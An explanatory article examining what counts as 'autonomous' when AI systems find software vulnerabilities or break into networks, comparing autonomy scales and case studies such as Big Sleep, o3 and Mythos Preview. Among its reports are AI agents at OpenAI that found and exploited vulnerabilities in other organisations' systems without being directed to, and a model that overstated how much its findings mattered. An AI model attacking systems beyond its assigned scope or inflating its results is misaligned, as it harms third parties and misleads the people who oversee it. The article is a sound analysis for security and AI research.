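# What counts as autonomous when AI finds software vulnerabilities or breaks into networks

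## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the claims made about AI

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not allow, such as handing over a list of passwords or running a stranger's commands. Almost every large program contains some. Security researchers look for them so that the software's makers can fix them, while criminals and intelligence services use them to get into other people's computers. Both groups have long used automatic tools, but skilled people did the difficult part of the work. Since 2024, companies and researchers have repeatedly announced that an AI system found a real vulnerability, or broke into a network, on its own. Nearly every such announcement has started an argument, often between people who agree about what happened on the computers but disagree about what counts as "autonomous", "found", "real" or "zero-day".

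### The life of a flaw

Album is an imaginary program that people install on a web server to show their photographs. In 2019 one of its programmers writes the code that stores a photograph's caption. The code sets aside a fixed amount of memory and never checks whether the caption fits, so a caption that is too long spills into memory that holds something else. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. This one is accidental, but researchers sometimes put flaws, called planted bugs, into a program on purpose to measure how well a person or an AI finds them.

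For seven years nobody notices. Then in March 2026 a researcher reads the code, or has an AI read it, and sees the missing check. Album now has a zero-day: a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so that no fix exists. (The maker has had zero days to work on one.)

So far the researcher only suspects a flaw. Another part of Album may shorten long captions before they reach the faulty lines, which would prevent the problem. The simplest way to confirm the flaw is to send a test copy of Album a very long caption and see whether it crashes. But a different flaw may have caused the crash. To check for this, the scoring of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities on which researchers test AI models, includes running the same input on the repaired version of the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version doesn't crash, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities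 overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress.

An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The caption that crashes Album is a crude exploit, because it takes the website down. An exploit that makes Album run the attacker's own commands is much harder to write, because the overflow has to change memory in a precise way and operating systems have defences against this. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are therefore different skills, and an AI can get better at one faster than at the other. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploit-writing (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It was unclear how far the model had advanced at finding vulnerabilities.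 Organisations with access to it disclosed far more of them, but Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding.

The researcher now writes to Album's maintainers, who have many such messages to triage, which means sorting the reported flaws into real, false, duplicate and unimportant ones. Mythos Preview's search of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were, but somebody still had to look into all five reports. It is fair to say either that an AI found a flaw or that it made five guesses and people confirmed one.

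Album's maintainers decide that the caption flaw is real, and it gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme, including many large software makers, assign the numbers, and the entry usually stays blank until a fix is ready. For example, CVE-2025-3248 is a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. People can use the number to check that they are talking about the same flaw. It is weaker evidence that the flaw is serious, because trivial flaws get numbers too and some serious ones never do.

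Most entries also carry a severity score for how much harm the vulnerability could do, usually on the 0 to 10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. Each flaw is scored separately, so the scores can understate the danger of flaws used together. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried Mythos Preview, noted that it could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit.

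In June the maintainers release a patch, a new version of Album that checks the caption's length. Strictly speaking, the flaw stopped being a zero-day in March, when the maintainers read the researcher's message, though many practitioners keep using the word until a fix is out. From June on, it is a known vulnerability by anyone's usage, meaning one that has been disclosed or patched but can still be exploited on systems whose owners have not updated them. Practitioners call this an "N-day", where N is the number of days since disclosure. The computer scientist Craig Costello says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that everyone can see a patch at once, but "it only protects you once you've installed it". Many owners are slow to install patches. Google Cloud cites a 2026 study by Verizon, covering more than 13,000 organisations, in which only 26% of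 the flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities had a complete fix in place.

Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old code with the new. Exploits need confirming, just as vulnerabilities do. After two vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

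Attackers might use the caption flaw before or after the patch. If a criminal group had found the missing check in February and used it against Album sites, that would have been zero-day exploitation in the wild, meaning by actual attackers against systems they do not own, rather than in research. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. If the group waited until July and attacked sites that had not updated, it would be exploiting a known vulnerability, which is more common. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google group that tracks attackers, as saying that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues".

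Some cases fall between research and real attacks. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery of it may have prevented that, so there may have been no victims.

For an attacker, the caption flaw is only a way in. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network and whatever the intruder does inside: looking round the server, collecting passwords, moving to other machines, copying or destroying data. It may not need a vulnerability, since a stolen password can also give access. Researchers can test AI at this without harming anyone by using a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives an AI an objective on such a network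 and counts how many steps of a prepared attack path the AI completes.

### Agents, harnesses and the people around them

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. Software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to start Album and give it a long caption. The software carries out the request and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. In a June 2026 attack investigated by the security company Sysdig, an agent hit an error and sent out a corrected version 31 seconds later, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools and may also split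 the task among several models, repeat the search a thousand times, or discard any result that doesn't cause a crash. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers using free, ready-made harnesses and experimenting with their own. If a model in an elaborate harness finds the caption flaw, much of the credit may belong to whoever wrote the harness.

A human in the loop is a person whose decision or approval the system needs while it is running. By this definition, somebody who writes the harness, picks Album as the target and reads the results the next morning is outside the loop, even though nothing would have happened without them. This term is also used loosely. Palo Alto Networks (2025) wrote that one attack marked the end of the need for a human in the loop and the arrival of a supervisor "on the loop". But in that attack a person checked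 that each phase was complete before the next one began, which looks a lot like approval.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a stated date, such as "Will an AI find a zero-day in widely used software before 1 May 2026?", and people answer with a probability. Several websites collect these forecasts, and some let people bet money on them. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding, after the deadline, whether the answer is yes or no. A common way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Suppose that Album is widely used, that an AI found the caption flaw in March, and that the CVE entry and the patch became public in June. The answer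 is yes if the rules go by the date of discovery, but no if they require a published CVE before the deadline. The same forecaster's score would be more than five times worse under the second rule, even though the AI did the same thing in both cases.

### The first autonomous attack, several times over

Real announcements run into the same trouble. In September 2026 Google said it had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). Three other parties had by then announced something close to one:

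- Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November 2025. It put the AI's share of the tactical work at about 80 to 90 percent, with people supervising, as Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* relates.
- Sysdig said in July 2026 that a model's own decisions had driven a ransomware attack (one that locks up a victim's data and demands payment) from end to end. It added that a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim, CyberScoop reports.
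- Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described an agent that started attacks without human intervention, in a campaign where the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. IT Brew dates that report to 30 July 2026.

In November Google itself announced the first one, an attack system that went from a newly released patch to a break-in with no human in the loop. This may not conflict with Google's September denial. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports a narrower denial, that Google had not yet seen fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days. The November system worked from patches, so its vulnerabilities were already known.

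Suppose a company announces that its AI autonomously found a real zero-day in Album. Does "autonomously" mean that nobody intervened, or that the AI chose its own course? What did people do before, during and after the run? How much did the harness contribute, and would a different model in the same harness have done as well? Was the target Album as people actually run it, or a copy with a planted bug on a cyber range? Was the flaw new, and could anyone have used it to do harm?

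## Automation and autonomy

Most published definitions of "autonomous" require more than running without human intervention, but they differ on what else is needed. If the absence of intervention were enough, a dishwasher would be autonomous, and so would any program left to run unattended.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, calls a system automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system must be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control or oversight. By this standard, an AI told to search Album for flaws is automated, even if it works for a week. It would be autonomous if it could abandon Album for something else on its own, which most customers would consider a fault. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, an overview by a German research institute,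 notes that this definition of autonomy contradicts several others, in which people set the goal in advance.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, drew a more usable line in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Under its definitions, as quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), a system that follows fixed rules with no deviations is automated, while an autonomous one must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals". The board's 2012 definition, which Bornstein (2015) reproduces in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, was less strict. It also covered capabilities that merely make an action automatic, so a dishwasher would have counted as autonomous.

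*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This definition leaves out the machine's choices. A developer can use the same model to build one product that asks permission before every step and another that never asks.

Whether a person takes part is a separate question from whether the system makes any real choices. "Automated" fits a process that runs without a person, however it works internally. "Autonomous" is more useful for a system that also chooses among courses of action that nobody specified beforehand. The Defense Science Board drew roughly this distinction in 2016, but it is hard to apply to actual software.

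### A six-level scale borrowed from cars

The car industry grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, June 2025) adapted these levels to security tools. It argues that vendors were selling automated products as autonomous ones and that customers might stop supervising them as a result. Most of the tools on the scale do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

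| Level | What the person and the system do | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | The person does everything unaided, without even a text editor | None ("impossible in practice") |
| 1: Manual tools | Tools carry out commands, and the person makes every decision | Metasploit, Nmap |
| 2: LLM-assisted | A language model suggests plans and writes code, and the person carries out and supervises every action | PentestGPT |
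| 3: Semi-automated | The AI scans, exploits and reports in well-defined situations, and the person handles unusual cases, validation and fixes | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | The AI also proposes fixes and covers the whole assessment with minimal intervention, and the person still oversees it | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | The AI handles every task in all conditions without human intervention | None |

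Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, and CAI is the only tool the paper names at Level 4. Its main example of overstated autonomy is XBOW, whose product competes with CAI. These commercial interests don't make the scale wrong. Mayoral-Vilches doesn't claim the top level for CAI and calls it "semi-autonomous" because it still needs human insight in complex situations. But four months later, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) gave "CAI autonomous system" as an example of Levels 4 to 5, while a heading in the same document still called CAI semi-autonomous.

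One problem with the scale is that it combines how many kinds of task a system performs with how little help it needs. To reach Level 4, a system must propose fixes, which a criminal has no reason to want. An agent that broke into a hundred companies without supervision would therefore be rated only Level 3.

The top two levels of Mayoral-Vilches's security scale are hard to tell apart. The checklist of tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) is identical for both, so the difference must lie in the range of conditions and the need for oversight. On the car scale, set out in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a Level 4 car works only within limits, such as on certain roads, but needs no driver ready to take over, whereas Mayoral-Vilches's Level 4 still needs a supervisor. A tool that only tested websites, with nobody watching,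 would match Level 4 for cars but have no obvious place on the security scale. ISO/SAE list "autonomous" among the terms they advise against using.

XBOW's staff checked its reports before sending them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay people who report flaws, to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches counts this as a human in the loop and argues that any point at which a person can veto something rules out Level 5. If HackerOne changed its policy and XBOW stopped these reviews, one obstacle to Level 5 would disappear even though XBOW's code hadn't changed. That result is defensible if autonomy belongs to the people and software together, but odd if it is supposed to describe what the software can do.

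*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades systems very differently, on a four-level scale from 0 for those that only make recommendations to 3 for those that plan and act from end to end with minimal or no human intervention. VulnBot, which Mayoral-Vilches classes as semi-automated, is at level 3. So are 39 of the 47 offensive systems graded, compared with only 5 of the 35 defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues note that the levels describe the authority designers give a system, not the ability of its model. Offensive research systems often run in isolated test environments, where a mistake does little harm, whereas a defensive agent might disconnect a machine that a hospital is using. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI is better at attack than at defence.

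*Defining AI Agents*, a review published in September 2026, states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. It describes another scale based on the levels used for self-driving cars, whose top grade requires an AI to perform all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that hacks extremely well but can do nothing else would not reach that grade.

### Autonomy as a partnership

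Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, writes that full cyber autonomy will arrive when any computer user, whatever their technical background, can fend off attacks without relying on experts. Ko expects people to stay involved even then, because "autonomy is not full automation, but more of a man-machine symbiosis", in which the person contributes strategy and the software contributes speed and scale. In the first three of Ko's four expected phases, tools combine data from many machines, then respond to simple events by fixed rules, then take over routine operations such as auditing software for flaws. In the fourth, users state a strategy in plain language and the tools carry it out, which Ko thought would take artificial general intelligence.

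Here the user seems to gain autonomy, by no longer depending on specialists. This makes it less strange that "full" autonomy still involves a person. It also means that an agent working from one plain-language instruction looks quite close to Ko's final phase, whereas Mayoral-Vilches counts the person who writes the prompts and judges the findings as a human in the loop. But Ko uses the term inconsistently. The same chapter says that the world first saw "cyber autonomy" in 2016, in a contest between machines with no people taking part.

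### Was the milestone passed before language models?

A fuzzer is a program that feeds random input to software until the software crashes. Many modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach somewhere new, and randomly change them. To fuzz Album, somebody writes a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code for storing captions. The fuzzer can then run for months, and it will probably try an overlong caption before long. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzzed open-source software since 2016.

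In August of that year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. According to DARPA (2016), seven machines competed for more than eight hours on custom software that nobody had analysed before, in which the organisers had hidden flaws. Each machine had to find the flaws, write exploits that worked against its rivals, and patch its own programs without breaking them or slowing them down. Brumley (2018), whose team built the winner, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the machines had no connection to the outside world. Computerworld reported that the teams watched from a cordoned-off area. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge brought in language models.

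The winning machine, Mayhem, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and the other 33% by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would send a program down a particular path. Often symbolic execution reached a promising stretch of code and the fuzzer then took over. Communications of the ACM reported that Mayhem later finished last of 15 in a tournament against human hackers, though Brumley notes that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

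A sceptic about recent announcements can use this history in a short argument:

1. A system finds a flaw autonomously if it finds the flaw while running without a person.
2. Fuzzers and the Cyber Grand Challenge machines ran without a person.
3. They found flaws.
4. So machines were finding flaws autonomously before anybody used language models for it.

The contest is open to the objection that the machines didn't find anything, because the organisers had planted the bugs and knew where they were. The argument doesn't rest on the contest alone, though. Brumley's team also ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system, and it found 13,875 new bugs. Most of these were probably only crashes, but Mayhem produced 250 exploits that gave access to a command line. The cost was 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

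If the machines don't count as running without people because people built them, chose the targets and programmed in the techniques, then no language-model agent does either, since people do these things for all of them. Mayoral-Vilches argues much the same about XBOW, calling it a team of researchers using AI to automate part of their work, because people write its prompts, attach its tools and guide its decisions. Mayoral-Vilches can accept that the argument applies to every agent, having concluded that no autonomous security AI exists, but a company that has just announced an autonomous discovery can't.

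The more common reply is that the definition is wrong because running without a person is only automation. Computerworld made this point at the time, reporting that the machines applied preset policies and did not use AI that learns as it goes. DARPA's announcement, however, called the machines both "automated" and "autonomous" without distinguishing between them.

Someone could also accept the whole argument and reply that the milestone was always about AI. That reply works only if Mayhem wasn't AI. DARPA's Mike Walker, who ran the contest, placed Mayhem in the tradition of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Like Mayhem, Deep Blue didn't learn as it played, and most people were happy to call it AI. Limiting the claim to language models avoids this problem, but then autonomy isn't what made the event new.

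### Can "adapts to the unexpected" be made exact?

Under Mayoral-Vilches's definition, an autonomous system must adapt in situations its designers never explicitly programmed it to handle. This definition can defend recent announcements against the argument above only if it excludes fuzzers and Mayhem but includes agents built on language models.

If adapting means succeeding on something the designers had never seen, then Mayhem adapted in the Cyber Grand Challenge, where every program was new to the machines and their builders. A fuzzer pointed at any new program also adapts in this sense. If adapting means changing course in response to results, then modern fuzzers and thermostats both do it constantly.

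The Defense Science Board's test, whether a system composes and selects courses of action, works better. A plain fuzzer fails it because it composes inputs but no plans. Mayhem is harder to classify. It gave more computing power to programs that kept yielding bugs. It also weighed each patch against how much it would slow the program, and might leave a flaw unpatched if the slowdown exceeded 5% and no attack seemed likely. Once, when a team of human experts suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, Mayhem produced an exploit. Still, Mayhem chose only among types of action that its programmers had given it. An agent also works from a list of tools, but if one of them is a command line, the agent can run any program it can write. This gives it a far wider range of actions than Mayhem had, though the difference is still one of degree.

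Brumley suggests another test, based on the idea that a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability people have programmed it to look for, while people invent new kinds of attack. One example is the timing attack, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long a computer takes to respond. Mayhem fails this test. But nobody programs a list of flaws into a language model, so an agent built on one passes even when it repeats a technique from a textbook it was trained on. If the test instead requires inventing a technique that is new to the world, nearly all agents fail, as do most professional hackers.

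A test of breadth looks more promising. The tester lists the situations a system was built for, moves it outside them without modifying it, and sees whether it still reaches its goal. A fuzzer connected to Album's caption code can do nothing with a stolen password or a badly configured server. Mayhem, which analysed compiled programs, would not have got far with those either. A general-purpose agent can at least attempt all of them. The test excludes fuzzers, and other people could repeat it to check the result. However, the result is a range, not a yes or no, so somebody still has to decide how much breadth is enough.

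The argument from 2016 therefore holds if autonomy means working without people, but not if it means adapting to many kinds of situations. Either definition is reasonable, though a company can't fairly use the lenient one for its own product and the strict one to dismiss Mayhem.

### Four senses of independence

It is easier to compare announcements by asking what a system did independently than by asking whether it was autonomous. At least four things can vary separately:

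- Independence in set-up is how little a person had to prepare for the particular task, once the system itself existed.
- Independence in the choice of goal or target is how far the system picked what to look for or whom to attack.
- Independence in judgement during the run is how far the system, and not a person or a fixed script, decided what to do next.
- Independence in checking the result is how far the system established, without a person, that what it found was real.

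Here is how they apply to a fuzzer, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers over a network), and two agents searching Album for flaws.

| | Set-up | Goal or target | Judgement during the run | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Low: a person connects it to the code | None: a person picks the program | Low: a fixed procedure picks the inputs | Partial: it records the crash, and a person decides whether the crash matters |
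| Self-spreading worm | High once released | Partial: it picks the computers, but its author fixed the aim | Low: it follows a script | High: a running copy is proof of success |
| Agent given one prompt | High if the harness already exists | Low: a person named Album | High | Depends on whether it tests its own findings |
| Agent whose every step a person approves without reading | As above, plus a person who must stay and click | Low: a person named Album | High in practice, though a person formally decides | Depends on whether it tests its own findings |

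Worms are the most awkward case for anyone who equates autonomy with the absence of people. Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003 and inspired one of DARPA's challenges in 2016, sent copies of itself to random addresses. Nobody chose its victims individually, and nobody could easily have called it back. It fits the phrase "without human intervention", which appears in some AI companies' risk thresholds, better than most AI agents do. Yet it had no judgement. It could operate without people because the same few steps worked on every vulnerable machine.

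Even when an agent gets only one prompt, the wording affects how much it has to work out for itself. "Check whether the caption code handles long captions" tells the agent where the flaw is and what kind to look for. "Find a vulnerability in Album" leaves it to decide where to look, and "find a vulnerability in something popular" also lets it choose the target. A press release could truthfully describe any of these as one instruction followed by no human input. Autonomy also depends on who checks the result. An agent that crashes a test copy of Album has checked part of its own work, but if it only writes a confident report, somebody else has to do all the checking.

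Suppose the second agent asks permission 300 times and a person clicks "yes" each time without reading. This person is still a human in the loop, because the agent would stop without the clicks. Shahriar and colleagues' criteria would keep the system off their top level, and Mayoral-Vilches puts any system that requires human clicks at Level 3 at most. Similarly, under ISO/SAE's rules for cars, a driver who neglects to watch the road still counts as the driver. These rules make sense for deciding who is responsible, since the person could have stopped the attack at any time.

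They are less useful for deciding who found the flaw. If a script had clicked "yes" in place of the person, the agent would have taken the same steps, so the agent made the judgements during the run. This holds only if the person would have approved anything. A person who skims the requests and would have refused one to delete a database contributes something, even if that request never comes. A record of the approvals doesn't show what the person would have refused, but its timestamps can help, because half a second is too short to read a page of commands.

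## How much of the work people do when AI finds a vulnerability

Finding the caption flaw in Album involves eight jobs, and a person or a machine could do any of them. Three come before the search: choosing Album as the target, narrowing its code down to the parts worth reading, and writing the prompt. The fourth is the search itself, which turns up the missing check. The other four are confirming that a suspected flaw is real, discarding false suspicions, judging how much the flaw matters, and reporting it to the maintainers. "An AI found a vulnerability" might mean that the AI did nearly all of these jobs, or only the search.

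Three cases have public accounts detailed enough to divide up this way. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers, described how an agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's staff tested that model before announcing it in April 2026.

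| Stage | Big Sleep, 2024 | Heelan and o3, 2025 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the software | People | Heelan | People |
| Narrowing the code | People picked recent changes as starting points, and the agent explored from there | Heelan | The model ranked the files |
| Writing the prompt | People | Heelan | People, in one paragraph |
| Searching | The agent | o3 | Many copies of the agent |
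| Confirming | The agent, by crashing a test copy | Heelan | The agent, by running the software |
| Discarding false reports | Not described | Heelan | Another copy of the model, then people |
| Judging importance | People | Heelan | The model, then people |
| Reporting | People | Heelan | People |

### Choosing the software and narrowing the code

People chose the software in all three cases. Big Sleep's developers picked SQLite because a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had found a flaw there, and they wanted to see whether their agent could find a more serious one. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent a change to start from, asking it to look for related problems that the change might not have fixed. This is easier than searching without a starting point, because a program with one bug of a certain kind often has another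 like it. In the successful run, though, the flaw was only loosely related to the change, so the agent still had much of the searching to do.

Heelan was already auditing ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a flaw in it by hand. To see whether o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, made up of the code for one command, the functions that code calls, to a depth of three, and the code for handling connections. Heelan stopped at three because that included everything needed to understand the flaw. Someone who didn't already know the flaw would have had to guess where to stop. The prompt also named the type of flaw to look for, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

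o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan then supplied the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines, and o3 found it in only 1 run of 100. Narrowing the code therefore seems to have helped a great deal, though one success is too few to say by exactly how much. The new vulnerability turned up in the output of these longer runs. It was a use-after-free similar to the one Heelan had found by hand, in the code for logging off.

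Mythos Preview took over most of the work of narrowing the search. Anthropic's staff put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then started separate copies of the agent on the most promising files, using a one-paragraph prompt in which they essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. People designed this procedure, but it required no knowledge of any particular program, and they could reuse it across operating systems. Anthropic's staff did focus on memory errors, partly because they had the experience to check them.

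An expert's knowledge can also reach the AI through the prompt without outsiders noticing. Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, interviewed Peter Stöckli of GitHub, the code-hosting company, whose security team uses agents to audit software. Stöckli used to build systems for managing logins and access, and said this background heavily influenced the team's first prompts. Many of the flaws the agents found were in logins and access controls, partly because the models are good at spotting when one part of a program lacks a check that similar parts have. Stöckli added that newer models need less prompting and that too many instructions can now hold them back. The team tests prompts against each other and discards any instruction that doesn't help, so the prompts may be getting shorter while people still put a lot of work into them.

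The security company Irregular built a test suite to study how models behave in adversarial settings. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the suite turned up three zero-days, two in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Finding new flaws wasn't the goal, so an expert probably didn't steer the models towards a suspected flaw. This comes close to an AI finding a flaw that nobody asked it to find, but Irregular picked the software, and tests of offensive ability presumably tell a model to attack something. Irregular doesn't say who confirmed the vulnerabilities or how many false reports came with them.

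A clearer exception to the rule that people choose the target came in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems without anyone directing them there. *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, treats this as the first time that agents had both chosen their targets and completed attacks on them (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

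### Searching and confirming

In all three cases, people took no part in the search once a run started. Big Sleep's agent read the change to SQLite, formed a theory about what might be wrong, and tried a test that failed because its copy of SQLite lacked an extension. The agent looked for a built-in feature to use instead, and eventually crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was trying to trigger. It then worked out the cause and wrote a summary that the team called almost ready to report.

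However, the crash came from a debugging check that ordinary copies of SQLite don't contain. The agent had confirmed a bug, but Google's researchers worked out what would happen without the check and concluded that an attacker could probably exploit the flaw. They also tried to find the same bug by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as good as their agent at finding vulnerabilities.

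o3 had no tools at all, so it couldn't run the code and could only write reports about it. The confirming fell to Heelan. Reading the report on the new flaw, Heelan also realised that their own proposed fix for the earlier one was inadequate. Some of o3's reports on the earlier flaw had already pointed out the problem, while others had made the same mistake as Heelan. A person who does all the checking can evidently still learn something from the model.

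Mythos Preview could run the software, add debugging code, and try again when a theory failed. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a report containing a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it. For memory errors, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects the forbidden access as it happens, so there is little doubt that the bug is real. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an older model and this kind of check, and all of them were real. No equivalent tool exists for a login page that lets in the wrong people, because the program does nothing that a machine could easily recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate such flaws nearly as well. How independently an AI system can work at this stage therefore depends partly on the type of flaw.

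Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part in discovering or exploiting the vulnerability after the initial request. They apply the phrase to a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, for which the model produced a working exploit after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. They report that almost all the vulnerabilities they identified were found without human intervention after the prompt, but people helped develop some of the exploits. For several web browsers, the model found the flaws and wrote an initial exploit alone, and then staff worked with it to make the exploit more severe.

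This definition is clear and fairly demanding, but like "human in the loop", it leaves out the people who chose FreeBSD, built the harness and checked the result.

The same article reports that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on a remote computer, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is good evidence that the search doesn't always need an expert. Recognising success doesn't need one either, because anyone can see when an exploit works. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this, how many got nothing, or whether they used a harness that security experts had written. Engineers at an AI company also know more about using AI models than most people do.

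### The output that outsiders don't see

An AI that flagged every line of Album as dangerous would find the caption flaw. If a company published only the line with the flaw, its AI would seem more capable than it is. Outsiders need to know how many attempts the AI made and how many of its reports were wrong to judge how much of the discovery was its own.

In Heelan's first experiment, 8 of the 100 runs on the shorter code found the flaw, 66 reported no bug, and there were 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain.) For the longer code, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. If the chance of success in one run is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Repetition can therefore make an unreliable searcher quite useful, as long as somebody picks out the right answer.

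Crediting either Heelan or o3 alone with finding the new flaw would be misleading. A commenter on Heelan's post argued that Heelan, not o3, had technically discovered it while reviewing the model's false positives. Nobody would have known about the flaw if Heelan had deleted the output. But Heelan had missed it while auditing the same code, and o3's report gave its location and explained its cause. Finding one good report among fifty bad ones takes skill, but it is a much smaller search than finding a subtle error in 12,000 lines of code.

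Carlini and colleagues give similar figures for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure only makes sense with hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. They were more selective when they demonstrated exploits for known Linux vulnerabilities. The model picked 40 promising vulnerabilities from a list of 100 and successfully exploited more than half of them. Staff then chose two to describe in detail.

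Other announcements report successes without giving the total number of attempts or candidates. Google Project Zero described one successful run of Big Sleep without saying how many runs had failed. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents, had found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows. The company didn't publish a false positive rate or say how many candidates it had started with, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*.

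In a later trial of MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or real bugs too trivial to report, so the share left out is not an error rate. Someone who saw only the 99 reports would have a very incomplete picture of what the system produces.

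### How much expert help the models needed

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic's announcement, several companies that had tried the new models described much more human involvement. They consistently found that the models did best alongside experienced researchers who could guide the work and separate exploitable flaws from noise, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks had found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the reports were false positives, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching. XBOW found Mythos Preview weaker at validating exploits than at auditing source code, and said the model sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice.

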